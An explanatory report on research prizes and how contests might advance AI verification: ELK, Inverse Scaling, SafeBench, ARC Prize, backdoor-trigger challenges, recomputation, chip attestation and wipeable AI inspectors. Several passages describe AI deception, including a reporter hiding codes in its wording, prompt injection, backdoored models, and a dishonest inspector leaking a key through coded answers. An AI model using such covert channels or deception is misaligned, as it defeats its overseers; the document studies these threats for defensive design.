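Sources disagree about whether the most famous prize on AI Impacts' list was paid. The British government offered the Longitude Prize in 1714 for a way to find a ship's position at sea. AI Impacts lists it as awarded to the clockmaker John Harrison, but Khan writes that the government never paid it out. According to Brunt and colleagues, Harrison received part of the money in 1773, after a bitter dispute over the conditions.

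*Federal Prize Competitions* (Crawford and Wulkan, 2021), a CSET report, found 814 US federal competitions from 2010 to 2020, with total prizes of about $243 million. The prizes averaged about $300,000 per competition and equaled 0.02% of federal research and development spending in those years. Most of the competitions were for work that a small team could do without much equipment. The goal was software in 235 of them and ideas in 202, while only 77 were for hardware or a demonstration of working technology. AI was the subject of 71, which offered a total of $21 million in prizes.

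Crawford and Wulkan note that the government's archive is incomplete. It also lists the prizes agencies offered, so the total of 814 shows how popular prizes became but not how many led to anything useful. Some clearly did. For example, one agency spent $20,000 on a contest for software that could spot unacceptable terms in licence agreements, and got three tools it could license.

CSET counted 129 federal competitions in 2024, including 27 on AI or cybersecurity with awards of about $36 million. It says such contests rarely fail, because even one without a winner can set a benchmark for the field. Almost any prize would succeed by that standard, so a funder who wants a working device needs a stricter one.

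### Four well-known contests

| Contest | Who paid | Purse | Entrants' spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari X Prize, 1996–2004 | Philanthropy | $10 million | Over $100 million | Won |
| DARPA driving contests, 2004, 2005 and 2007 | Government | $1 million, $2 million and $3.5 million | Perhaps $50 million for the first contest | No winner in 2004; won in 2005 and 2007 |
| Google Lunar X Prize, 2007–2018 | A company (Google), through a non-profit organiser | $30 million | Teams raised over $300 million | Main prize unclaimed |
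| Netflix Prize, 2006–2009 | A company | $1 million | Mostly the entrants' own time | Won |

**The Ansari X Prize.** The non-profit X Prize Foundation offered $10 million for the first private, reusable spacecraft that could carry people to the edge of space twice within two weeks. Twenty-six teams entered, 18 of them from outside the established aerospace industry, according to Challenge Works' summary of a 2011 study by Luciano Kay. Scaled Composites, a small Californian aircraft company, won in October 2004. Its backer Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, had spent more than twice the prize money.

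Challenge Works puts the subsequent contract with Virgin Galactic, a space tourism company, at $250 million. Virgin Galactic first flew commercial passengers to space in June 2023, almost 19 years after the winning flight. The prize succeeded in producing a prototype, but turning it into a service took far longer than the contest. Kay concluded that the prize sped up work already under way. He found a clearer case of new work in a $2 million NASA contest for small rocket-powered landers, a niche where nobody had been active.

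**The DARPA driving contests.** In 2004, DARPA offered $1 million for the driverless vehicle that completed a 142-mile course in the Mojave Desert fastest. The best entry covered less than eight miles. DARPA doubled the prize and held a second contest 18 months later. Five vehicles finished the 132-mile course, and a team from Stanford University won. In 2007, DARPA moved the contest to mock city streets with traffic. Six vehicles finished, and Carnegie Mellon University won the top prize of $2 million. By then DARPA no longer relied on prizes alone and had given 11 teams up to $1 million each for development.

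Challenge Works' *A Guide to Challenge Prizes* (2026) credits DARPA's driverless-vehicle contests with starting an industry. The leader of Stanford's winning team and the technology lead of Carnegie Mellon's both later ran Google's driverless-car project, which became the robot-taxi company Waymo. Velodyne, which had built laser sensors for five of the six top-ranked teams in 2007, won contracts with Google and several vehicle makers. The military, for which DARPA had organised the contests, gained less. It fell far short of Congress's target of making a third of its ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015.

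Rethink Priorities describes a doctoral study by Sigurdson that compared participants in the 2005 contest with similar researchers who had stayed out, in a sample of more than 1,600. In the ten years after the contest, participants' number of different co-authors per year rose by 31% relative to the others, and they published more often with people from other disciplines. This is the best support so far for IFP's argument that a prize can draw talent into a small field. The evidence is still indirect, because researchers who entered may already have been more sociable than those who didn't, and co-author counts don't measure whether the cars improved.

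In 2007, Google put up $30 million for the Google Lunar X Prize, including $20 million for the first privately funded team to land a craft on the Moon, move it 500 metres and send back high-definition video. The organisers extended the deadline repeatedly. In January 2018, they announced that none of the five remaining teams would launch by the final deadline in March, and the main prize went unclaimed. The organisers had paid out about $6 million for intermediate achievements.

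Some of the teams kept going. SpaceIL, an Israeli non-profit, spent about $100 million and crashed on the Moon in April 2019. The Japanese company ispace, which had run another of the five teams, crashed there in 2023 and again in 2025. In 2024, the first soft landing by a private company was made by Intuitive Machines, which had never entered the contest. The prize helped create a group of organisations that could attempt a landing, but no team reached the Moon in time to collect it.

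**The Netflix Prize.** Netflix, then mainly a company that rented DVDs by post, recommended films by predicting how many stars a customer would give them. In 2006 it published about 100 million past ratings and offered $1 million for predictions 10% more accurate than its own, which meant reducing the typical error from about 0.95 stars to about 0.86. It scored entries on ratings it had withheld. More than 40,000 teams registered. In 2009, a group formed by merging three of the leading teams won with an improvement of 10.06%. A rival matched its score but submitted about 20 minutes later.

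Netflix never put the full winning system into use. Two of its engineers said in 2012 that the extra accuracy did not justify the work of building it into the service. The company was also moving from DVDs to streaming, where it could see what people watched and relied less on star ratings. It did adopt two of the 107 methods combined in an entry that won a $50,000 interim prize in 2007. The team reported spending more than 2,000 hours on that entry. Netflix therefore got most of its practical benefit early and cheaply, from part of an entry that had not reached the target.

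The ratings Netflix released for its contest created a privacy risk. Netflix had removed customers' names, but two computer scientists showed that anyone who knew a few of a person's ratings and their rough dates could often find that person's full record. Netflix had announced a second contest with more personal data, but cancelled it in March 2010 after a lawsuit and questions from the Federal Trade Commission. A verification contest that published telemetry from a working data centre would carry the same risk, since entrants might learn more from the readings than the owner meant to reveal. An organiser could avoid this by running its own jobs on its own chips and publishing that telemetry instead.

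### Would it have happened anyway?

Supporters of prizes often cite how much entrants spend for each dollar in the purse. Rethink Priorities guesses that large prizes typically attract two to ten times their value in private money, but the underlying figures vary widely and it has not checked them. It quotes an estimate that teams competing for the Ansari X Prize spent 40 times the $10 million purse, or $400 million. Brunt et al. and Challenge Works both put the spending at just over $100 million.

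A high ratio of entrants' spending to prize money is not evidence that a prize worked. That spending is a cost, and some entrants would have spent the money anyway. The lunar teams raised about ten times the purse, and none landed. The ratio does show that entrants hoped to gain something besides the prize, such as customers, publicity or a place in history. A sponsor in a field that offers none of these should not expect entrants to spend as much.

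It is hard to know what prize winners would have done without a contest. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon had driven across the United States in 1995 in a car that steered itself about 98% of the way, nine years before DARPA's first race. The effect of an older prize is even less clear. At an exhibition in Philadelphia in 1876, a representative of the Royal Agricultural Society saw that the American manufacturer Cyrus McCormick had a machine that could cut and bind corn. The Society offered a gold medal for such a machine at its show the next year, rejected every entry, including McCormick's, and then gave him the medal in 1878 for an improved version. The medal may have hastened the improvement, but McCormick was already working on the machine and could sell it to farmers across the United States.

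Driverless cars would very probably have arrived without DARPA. Its contests may have brought them forward by some years by bringing the right people together and showing investors that the problem could be solved. Nobody has measured how many years, because there was only one set of contests and no similar technology without a prize to compare it with.

Experiments on prizes have answered narrower questions. Challenge Works describes one by Graff Zivin and Lyons (2021), who randomly assigned entrants in a software contest to compete for either a single $15,000 prize or ten smaller prizes with the same total. About a third of each group submitted something, and the average quality was similar, but judges found the entries for the single prize more novel. This helps a sponsor decide how to divide a purse, but not whether to offer grants instead.

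### What the successful contests had in common

A few patterns hold across these four contests and two societies, though the sample is too small to establish rules. Challenge Works has published a list of conditions for a good prize, but it earns its income from running prizes.

The successful sponsors tested something close to what they ultimately wanted. DARPA gave teams the route only two hours before the start, so a vehicle could not rely on a memorised course through the desert. The agricultural society tested reapers in a field. Netflix's score was equally clear, but it measured a proxy for what the company needed, and entrants raised it by making their systems more complicated. A prize for workload classification could have the same problem if the winning entry combined a hundred models and was too slow and complicated to run in a data centre.

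The organisers of successful prizes were also willing to withhold the award and offer it again. DARPA's first contest looked like a failure, but the second followed soon enough for teams to build on what they had learned. Patience was not enough for the lunar prize, which nobody won even though its organisers waited more than ten years.

Money from outside the prizes seems to have made more difference than the prize money. Paul Allen could afford to spend more than the Ansari X Prize was worth, and Virgin wanted the technology that came out of it. By 2007, Volkswagen and General Motors were sponsoring teams in DARPA's driverless car contest. In the Google Lunar X Prize, a Moon landing cost several times the main prize, so teams had to persuade investors that there would be customers afterwards. NASA was the obvious customer, but it didn't choose its first companies to compete for deliveries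 to the Moon until November 2018, eight months after the contest closed.

AI verification resembles the lunar prize more than the others in this respect, because the states that might need the technology have not promised to buy it. A cheap contest on recorded data could still attract entrants, as Netflix's did. The sponsor of a hardware prize would probably have to share the cost of the work and find a customer for the result.

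## Prizes tried in AI safety and in arms-control inspection

AI safety researchers have run several prizes since 2017, and the US State Department and the International Atomic Energy Agency have each held a contest for ideas or tools to support inspections. These contests are closer to AI verification than spaceflight prizes are, though none required entrants to detect training in a data centre. They differ mainly in how the organisers picked winners. Some relied on expert judges, and others scored entries against a test or an answer that entrants could not see.

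### Prizes decided by expert judges

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, ran a contest on "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), which aims to make an AI system answer simple questions honestly when its internal calculations already contain the answer. In the center's main example, an AI predicts what a camera will show in a room with a diamond in it. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera, the predicted video looks normal, even though the AI's internal state may include the theft. A second program, the "reporter", is supposed to read that internal state and describe what happened. But a reporter trained on human feedback can do just as well by saying whatever a person watching the video would believe.

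Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a written training strategy. A strategy could win without solving the problem, as long as it withstood every counterexample the center had published so far. If several people submitted similar ideas, the center could publish a counterexample to them, which later entries then had to withstand too. Staff also offered to read rough outlines and tell people whether they were on the right track.

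According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, the contest drew 197 proposals. The center awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody received the $50,000 it had offered for the best kind of entry.

For one group of entries, the size of the award depended on how pessimistic the judges considered an assumption to be. These entries proposed rewarding the reporter for answers that a second AI found useful, on the theory that honest answers carry the most useful information. A reporter could defeat this by hiding a code in its choice of words. The judges thought such a code would almost always be available, so they gave proposals with this flaw only an honourable mention, worth $1,000. Some entrants addressed this flaw by stripping out the wording and checking answers for consistency. The judges could still break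 those versions, but only by assuming that the reporter could hide its code in facts nobody could check. They considered that a substantial extra assumption and awarded these entries prizes of at least $5,000.

The Alignment Research Center acknowledged that it had made many "fuzzy judgment calls", had applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest and would not have time to correct mistakes. Its *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the center would have given $15,000 to Holden Karnofsky, but he was ineligible because he sat on its board.

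Most of the proposals explored approaches the center had already considered, though several contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to it. $274,000 looks like a high price for the new ideas alone, but the center had said in advance that a major purpose was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing, and it was willing to pay for ideas it already had. Some anecdotal evidence suggests this worked. People organised weekend retreats around the problem, and at least one newcomer who moved to Berkeley to work on it later became a research resident at Anthropic. Nobody seems to have followed up the entrants systematically, the way Sigurdson did for DARPA's driving contest.

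**The Inverse Scaling Prize.** Later in 2022, another group offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which language models get worse as they get larger. Such tasks could reveal that models learn harmful habits in training. The group offered one grand prize of $100,000, up to five second prizes of $20,000 each, and up to ten third prizes of $5,000 each. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $49,500 to FAR.AI to support the contest.

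In the Inverse Scaling Prize, reviewers judged how important each task was, and the organisers ran the tasks on models that entrants had not been able to test, so an entrant could not win just by finding a quirk of one company's model. *Inverse Scaling Prize*, the announcement of the first-round winners, reports 43 submissions and four third prizes. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports 99 submissions and 11 prizes over both rounds. All 11 were third prizes, worth $55,000 in total, because the organisers found no problem robust and important enough for a higher prize.

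Most of the winning tasks were easy for people. In one, a model had to finish a famous quotation with an unexpected word, and larger models were more likely to give the usual ending. In another, larger models more often obeyed an instruction hidden in text they were only supposed to copy or capitalise. This problem, called prompt injection, has since become a serious security risk for AI agents that read web pages and emails.

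Some of the results did not last. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 reversed the trend on one of the winning tasks, which tested whether a model could judge a bet without being misled by its outcome. An earlier claim that larger models had solved several tasks was weaker, because the researchers had changed the tasks, for example by adding a worked example to the prompt. Withholding the $100,000 looks like the right decision, because a sponsor who had promised to pay for the best entry, however good, would have spent it on a finding that might not hold for the next generation of models.

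**SafeBench.** The Center for AI Safety opened the SafeBench competition in March 2024, promising a fixed set of awards for benchmarks, or standard tests, that measure risks from AI. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reports nearly 100 submissions and eight winners. Three winners received $50,000 each and five received $20,000 each, for a total of $250,000 from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. Judges considered how clearly a benchmark assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easy its measurements were to evaluate.

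SafeBench has the best record of practical use among these three contests, but most of that use may not be due to the prize. One winner, Cybench, consists of 40 professional-level hacking exercises and is the work of two Stanford research centres, according to a Stanford Law School article. The American and British AI safety institutes and Anthropic had already used Cybench to test models when the Center for AI Safety announced the award in 2025. Another winner, AgentDojo, tests whether AI agents resist prompt injection. Its co-developer Invariant Labs says it had released the benchmark the year before the award and presented it at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

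The contest was open for 11 months, so both teams may have known about the prize while they were working. But academics publish benchmarks anyway, and a contest that accepts published work will attract people who have already finished. The judges could be fairly sure the winning entries were useful because other people were already using them. However, a funder who wants research that would not otherwise happen gets less from a contest like this.

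Judging also takes up the time of experts, who are scarce in a small field. An earlier AI Alignment Prize, which ran from 2017 to 2019, received 40 and 37 entries in its first two rounds but only 12 and 10 in the last two. Its organisers noted two bottlenecks, a lack of prestige and the time the prize took to run. Delaney adds that entrants may learn to write what judges like to read. This is harder when a computer scores the entries.

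### The ARC Prize and its hidden puzzles

François Chollet, an AI researcher, and Mike Knoop founded the non-profit behind the ARC Prize in 2024. The prize has no connection with the Alignment Research Center. Its benchmarks contain puzzles that people can solve without training but that have been hard for AI systems. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few examples of coloured grids being transformed, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games with no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal.

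The 2026 ARC Prize offered $2 million across three tracks, one for each of two benchmarks and one for papers. Entrants submitted their systems through Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning contests. The systems ran there without internet access, so nobody could send the puzzles to a commercial model such as GPT or Claude. The final ranking used puzzles that only a few trusted people could see. Before receiving their official private scores, entrants had to publish their code under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, so a team could not wait to see whether it had won before deciding whether to share its methods.

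*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry in both puzzle tracks. The system had 12 hours on four modest Nvidia L4 chips for ARC-AGI-2, and nine hours on a single larger chip for ARC-AGI-3. Frieder started with an open model of 176 billion parameters, which is normally far too large for such hardware. Much of the paper is about making it fit by removing parts of the model and storing most of the rest at three bits per number. The limits applied only to the test run, so Frieder could also train the model further beforehand.

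The contest rewarded this kind of engineering as well as better reasoning. That would be a drawback for a sponsor who cared only about reasoning, but it could help in AI verification, because a classifier that has to run inside a sealed box in someone else's data centre will also have limited hardware. A contest could impose the same limit from the start.

The organisers announced the results on 4 December 2026. According to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), four teams scored above 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and shared a $150,000 bonus. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%, and EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) describes this as the first award of an ARC-AGI grand prize. The research group Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, short of the 100% needed for the track's $700,000 grand prize. Under the terms in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3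 Competition*, that prize carries over to the next annual contest. The organisers paid out nearly $1 million in total, about $450,000 of it to Chen.

A year earlier, the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 had been 24%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries in that contest, while Faisal gives 8,466 teams and 98,208 entries for 2026. The open models available to entrants had also improved a great deal, so the jump in scores may not be due to the prize alone. Frieder used an existing open model and an existing program for running coding agents. It is unknown how well entrants would have done with the previous year's models.

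The number of entries would have been impossible with human judges. The Alignment Research Center had trouble keeping its standards consistent over 197 proposals.

| Contest | Who or what decided | Entries | Money paid | Largest prize on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELK, 2022 | The center's researchers | 197 | $274,000 | $50,000, not awarded |
| Inverse Scaling, 2022 | Reviewers, with tests on unseen models | 99 | $55,000 | $100,000, not awarded |
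| SafeBench, 2024–2025 | A panel of judges | Nearly 100 | $250,000 | $50,000, awarded three times |
| ARC Prize, 2026 | Hidden puzzles, with separate awards for papers | 98,208, plus 708 papers | Nearly $1 million | $700,000, not awarded |

Some good ideas score badly at first. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, less than 1/2,000 the size of the one Frieder started with, reached 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard after being trained from scratch. Its score was far behind, but a researcher might learn more from it than from another well-tuned large model. The ARC Prize addresses this by giving separate awards for papers, which again requires human judges, but for fewer entries. First prize in 2026 went to Alexis Fox and co-authors, who gave a model a complete record of what it had seen and done and let it search that record with code.

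The 2026 contest also tried a way to reduce secrecy. The organisers set aside $75,000 for the best ARC-AGI-3 systems at two points during the contest, on condition that their makers published them. ARC Prize gave first place at the end of June to Tufa Labs for a system called "The Duck". Tufa Labs still won the track in December, after publishing its methods halfway through. This single case supports Delaney's suggestion of interim prizes in return for sharing. However, the teams had built on free models, so they probably gave up less by publishing than a company with hardware to sell would.

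### Why a laboratory's score is not a contest result

AI companies' models also take the ARC tests, under different rules. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reported a score of 62.7% for that model, at a cost of $26,000. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, later scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% with software adapted to OpenAI's models. The 100% score could not win the $700,000 because the model is closed and runs on OpenAI's servers. Tufa Labs' 72.56% is not comparable with these scores because its open system ran on one chip, without an internet connection, and played a different set of games.

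The ARC Prize testing policy explains why the foundation keeps two hidden sets of puzzles. Testing a company's model requires sending puzzles to that company's servers. The company must agree not to keep them, but the foundation accepts that some may leak over time, so it calls this set "semi-private" and keeps a separate private set for the contest. It also releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year, so that its main results do not depend on old puzzles for long.

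Another concern is overfitting, where a system does well on questions its makers have seen but worse on new ones. Before the foundation confirms a notable score from outside the contest, it compares the system's results on public and semi-private puzzles. For ARC-AGI-2, the two scores must be within three percentage points of each other. The organiser of a workload-classification prize could make the same comparison with published and unpublished power traces.

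The foundation's donors include AI laboratories. Under its policy, donors get no special access to the hidden puzzles, and staff with a stake in a company must stay out of decisions about testing it. The organisers have sole discretion over prizes, so people must still trust them even though scoring is automatic.

### Finding a fault the organiser knows about

The ARC puzzles have known answers because people wrote them. An organiser can also create a problem with a known answer by planting a fault for entrants to find. Delaney briefly describes one such contest, run by the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel with $50,000 in prizes. They put a backdoor in an AI model, so that a hidden trigger would make it behave differently, and published the model's weights. Entrants had to work out the trigger.

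Such a contest is easy to judge because anyone can feed the proposed trigger to the model and see what happens. A wrong guess fails no matter who made it. Delaney considers the contest a good example of a problem that is fun enough to attract publicity. In a comment on Delaney's essay, the organiser Austin adds that contests can help employers find people, and recalls that the newsletter ChinaTalk hired the winner of an essay competition as an editor.

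Planted faults are a large limitation because the organiser decides what they look like. Entrants may find a method that works well on that sort of backdoor but fails on one that somebody else designed. Solving the contest proves that the entrant found this trigger, but it is weaker evidence that the same method could establish that an unknown model has no backdoors.

The AIMO Interpretability Challenge, which took entries from July to October 2026, used faults that nobody had planted. It grew out of the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), a contest with $2.2 million in prizes for AI systems that solve new mathematical problems. Some of those systems get the right answer by relying on a superficial pattern in the question. Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* asks entrants to build a tool that examines a model and determines whether it is answering a given problem robustly.

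The organisers created the answer key by altering problems and checking how the models responded. The "robust" model in each pair was the highest-ranked one that passed all their checks, and the "spurious" model was the highest-ranked one they found relying on at least one spurious pattern. They then ran each entrant's tool on hidden cases on their own servers and ranked the tools by accuracy.

The label "robust" means only that a model passed these particular checks. If the model has a weakness that nobody tested for, a tool that correctly detects it will lose points. The organisers also gave entrants practice data covering every type of model in the final test. That is fair to contestants, but a verifier would not have advance samples of a cheating state's methods.

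Its treatment of hardware would be the easiest part for AI verification to copy. Anyone could submit a one-page research proposal, and the organisers gave successful applicants access to a cluster of up to 128 Nvidia H200 chips, or more if they could justify it. Entrants also got ready-to-run versions of the leading AIMO systems and reports on how the winning teams had trained them. AIMO had made those reports a condition of taking part. A separate track for models under 10 billion parameters let people compete with methods that would cost too much on the largest models.

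The announcement lists no cash prize. Entrants received access to hardware and models, a ranking, and a place in a widely followed field. For a researcher who could not otherwise afford to work on the problem, access to the chips may be worth more than a small chance of winning money. The organisers still had to choose whom to support, as a grant-maker would, but a one-page proposal is quick to write and read.

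### Two contests for arms-control inspectors

Governments have also used contests for arms control, on a small scale. In 2012, the US State Department launched the Innovation in Arms Control Challenge, with up to $10,000 in prizes. The department asked how the public could help make arms control more transparent, at a time when many people carried smartphones with cameras and other sensors. The judges gave first prize to Lovely Umayam, a graduate student, for Bombshelltoe, a website that explained nuclear issues through culture.

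The prize may have been good value as public education, but it did not give inspectors a new instrument, and the question had not required one. The question was so broad that the judges had to compare websites, games and apps with little in common, and $10,000 was not enough to build and test equipment.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, set a much narrower task in its 2017 Robotics Challenge. Its inspectors must regularly confirm that the used fuel in a reactor's storage pool is still there and has not been swapped for dummies. Used fuel makes the surrounding water glow faintly blue (Cherenkov radiation). Inspectors look for this glow through a special viewer, usually by leaning over the pool from a bridge, which is slow and awkward. The agency wanted a small floating robot that could carry the viewer across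 the water. A second task called for a ground robot that could move through a storage area and record the items in it.

Teams brought working robots to Brisbane, Australia, where the IAEA and CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, tested them. A floating robot from the Hungarian company Datastart did well enough for the IAEA to continue with it, and later trials took place at a nuclear power plant. Even after successful trials, the IAEA has to authorise a device before inspectors can rely on it.

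The IAEA had two advantages over the State Department. It planned to use the winning device itself, so it knew how large the robot could be and what the viewer had to see. It could also watch the robots do the job instead of judging a description. CAISI, running the contests that IFP proposes, or a private foundation offering a prize would not be in quite the same position, because the eventual users would be inspectors from two or more rival states, and no such inspectorate exists yet.

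The IAEA's task was also easier in one important way, because nobody in the trials tried to make the robot record false data, as a cheating state would with a power meter. The robot only had to float, steer and take clear pictures.

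## Which AI verification problems can be turned into a prize

Few AI verification problems are as easy to judge as the IAEA's pool robot. Four tests help to sort them:

1. The sponsor can write the goal down in advance, precisely enough that even the losers would agree on who won.
2. A judge can check a solution for far less than it costs to produce one.
3. The test includes someone trying to cheat.
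4. A solution to the contest task would also serve in a real agreement.

Money can make up for failing some of these tests. A rich sponsor can pay for expensive judging, for example, but a bigger prize won't help if the winning device solves the wrong problem. IFP's own examples, workload classification and faster cryptographic proofs, are both easy to score, but other techniques vary much more.

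### Recomputation

Recomputation is the easiest problem to turn into a prize, because a computer can score the entries by comparing results. It has been difficult because even an honest re-run may not match the original exactly. Rounding varies with the order in which a chip adds numbers, and that order depends on factors such as how many users' requests the chip is handling together. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a language model gave 80 different answers across 1,000 runs of the same prompt, even with deliberate randomness turned off.

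Their method tolerates small differences. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible token a score ℓ, the software adds random noise g multiplied by a "temperature" setting T, and the token with the highest total comes next. If the prover and verifier start from the same random seed, they get the same noise. The verifier can then work out which token v it would have chosen and compare it with the token c that the prover reported:

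gap = (ℓ(v) + T·g(v)) − (ℓ(c) + T·g(c))

The gap is zero when the tokens match, as over 98% did in the experiments. The verifier averages the gap over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average is higher than honest runs produce. With 300 tokens, this almost perfectly separated honest runs from runs on a cheaper, compressed version of the model. It was worse at detecting a small change in temperature on one model when the honest runs came from two kinds of chip. Amodo is using DiFR in its pilot system.

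In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) objects that a prover could exploit any tolerance. It could hide a message in its choice among acceptable tokens, or process an undeclared request alongside the declared ones and blame rounding for the change in the results. Cankaya found that standard software usually gives the same bits every time, provided the verifier knows the chip model, the software versions, the weights, how the operator split the model across chips and how many requests ran together. Of these, only the number of requests changes from moment to moment, so the prover would have to log one extra whole number per step. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software adds numbers in whatever order they arrive.

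Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and predicts, bit for bit, what several models of Nvidia chip will calculate. It has reproduced a complete pass through a small language model but is not yet optimized for speed. *Vosti* (2026) instead describes an inference system that fixes the order of operations for each token, with machine-checked proofs that other users' requests cannot change that order.

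For a prize, the organiser could run 10,000 jobs on its own chips while a separate team secretly alters 200 of them, for example by switching the model or slipping in an extra request. Entrants would have to reproduce every honest job exactly and flag every altered one, on a different model of chip and within a fixed computing budget. The budget could be generous, because a real verifier would check only a sample. If a share p of the jobs is false, and checking a false job always exposes it, then n random checks find at least one with probability

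1 − (1 − p)^n

Cankaya uses this formula in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* to calculate that 300 checks have a 95% chance of exposing a prover who falsifies 1% of its jobs. Catching a prover who falsifies 0.1% with the same probability takes 3,000. The number of checks needed does not depend on how many jobs the data centre runs.

Such a prize would not cover training. It also would not settle whether the prover's log includes every job, or whether someone has tampered with the machine that re-runs jobs.

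### Chip location and attestation

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 5 milliseconds is at most 750 kilometres away, since the signal must travel both ways. A cheat can only make the chip seem farther away, by delaying its answer. The chip signs its answer with a secret key so no other machine can answer for it. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate the method as highly effective and think it could be in use in about a year, though it reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse.

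An organiser could place chips at several sites, secretly move some of them, and ask entrants to detect every move of more than 300 kilometres within a day, without false alarms. Renting servers would keep the cost down. It would be harder to test whether a location check works against someone who tampers with the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that tampering could defeat such a check, and that current chips probably aren't secure enough to prevent it. If someone extracts the chip's key, a cheap computer at the declared address can respond to the check while the chip is in another country. The red team would therefore need chips it is allowed to destroy.

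Even a perfect solution would show only where a chip is, not what it is computing. Location is what a verifier needs to enforce a rule against smuggling, and knowing it would help stop a state from moving declared chips to a secret site.

In-person inspections can also be fooled. A 2026 US indictment alleges that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the scheme involved setting out non-working replica servers, with serial-number stickers, for inspectors to find. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the equipment runs. A contest for inspection tools should include some of these non-working replicas.

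Attestation relies on the same sort of secret key, and attackers would have an even clearer goal, which is to make a chip sign a false report about which program it ran. Anyone can check a forged report in seconds, so this problem would suit a bounty. But an unclaimed bounty would prove little, since a state that had found a way in would rather keep it secret than collect the money. A claimed bounty would usefully reveal a fault, although in many cases only the chip's designer could repair it. A prize for building something better would therefore have few possible winners, and a contract with the designer makes more sense.

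People disagree about how much attestation can already do. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that, as of May 2026, confidential computing gave limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks and was generally impractical for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. An article in Lawfare calls confidential computing "probably enough to get us started with verification". Both may be right, depending on whether the cheat is a company or the kind of determined state Harack warns about. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that a developer can also run other software without the feature, so the verifier needs a separate way to account for all of a chip's time.

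### Limiting a data centre to finished models

Delaney's main suggestion was to pay for devices that restrict an existing data centre to inference. One way to do this is to limit the traffic between groups of chips. A large training run spreads its work over thousands of chips, which exchange huge amounts of data at every step, while a finished model serving users needs little more than text going in and out. Engineers could therefore divide a data centre into groups of a few hundred chips, each big enough to run a model, and allow only a narrow, monitored link between each group and the outside. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware under international agreements, five of which include limits on bandwidth or delay.

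A contest sponsor could install each entry on a real cluster and give a red team control of the cluster for a month. An entry would win if inference still ran at 95% of its normal speed and the red team could not train a model to an agreed score on a test. This contest would have a clear goal and test entries against real attempts to cheat, but two groups of 256 chips would need 64 servers, which would cost about $26 million at $400,000 each. Few sponsors could run it unless somebody lent them a cluster.

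The device also wouldn't stop a cheat from retraining a model inside one group of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that newer training methods need less bandwidth. A limit that stops large training runs this year may therefore be too loose in two years, so the winning condition would need updating even after someone had met it.

A filter for network links would be one component that makes a much cheaper prize. Cankaya wants one on each link to remove messages hidden in the timing or headers of network traffic. Researchers at Rice University built such a filter on a programmable switch, but nobody has made a version with its logic fixed in hardware, which should be harder to subvert. A sponsor could test the filter with artificial traffic and without AI chips. To win, a filter would have to pass ordinary traffic at full speed while limiting an attacker's hidden channel to less than,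 say, 1,000 bits a second.

### AI inspectors that forget

Some rules depend on what a computation is used for, such as a ban on using a permitted model for covert propaganda, and a power meter can't check compliance with them. One proposal is to let an AI read the confidential records inside a sealed room, report one short answer and then be wiped. Cankaya describes an early inspector that Hausenloy and Li built on Anthropic's Claude. It judged from telemetry whether a cluster was being used to train a model. Another system, Agentic Witnessing, limits its inspector to four answers: true, false, unsure or error.

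A choice among four answers carries at most two bits, but a dishonest inspector could leak a 256-bit encryption key in 128 answers by using them as a code. The two sides would therefore have to limit the number of questions. Cankaya also proposes that several computers, each trusted by a different party, agree on an answer before it leaves the room.

To wipe a machine, the verifier fills its memory with random data that cannot be compressed, then requests randomly chosen pieces and times the replies. A machine that still held other data would not have room for all the random data, and fetching the missing pieces from elsewhere would take longer. Cankaya estimates that a wipe would take tens of minutes for working memory and hours for storage drives. Amodo has run first experiments. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that timing replies over a network can distinguish a server's own memory from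 its neighbour's.

Wiping a server would make a good prize problem by itself. A red team would control one server, try to preserve a file through the wipe, and win if it could produce the file afterwards. The judge would only have to compare that file with the original.

Judging the inspector's answers is harder. An organiser could plant clear violations in a set of records and let a red team add text designed to mislead the inspector. In borderline cases, though, the organiser would have to rely on opinion to decide the right answer, much as the ELK prize judges did. The states would also have to agree on an AI model that neither suspected of containing a backdoor.

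### Data centres nobody has declared

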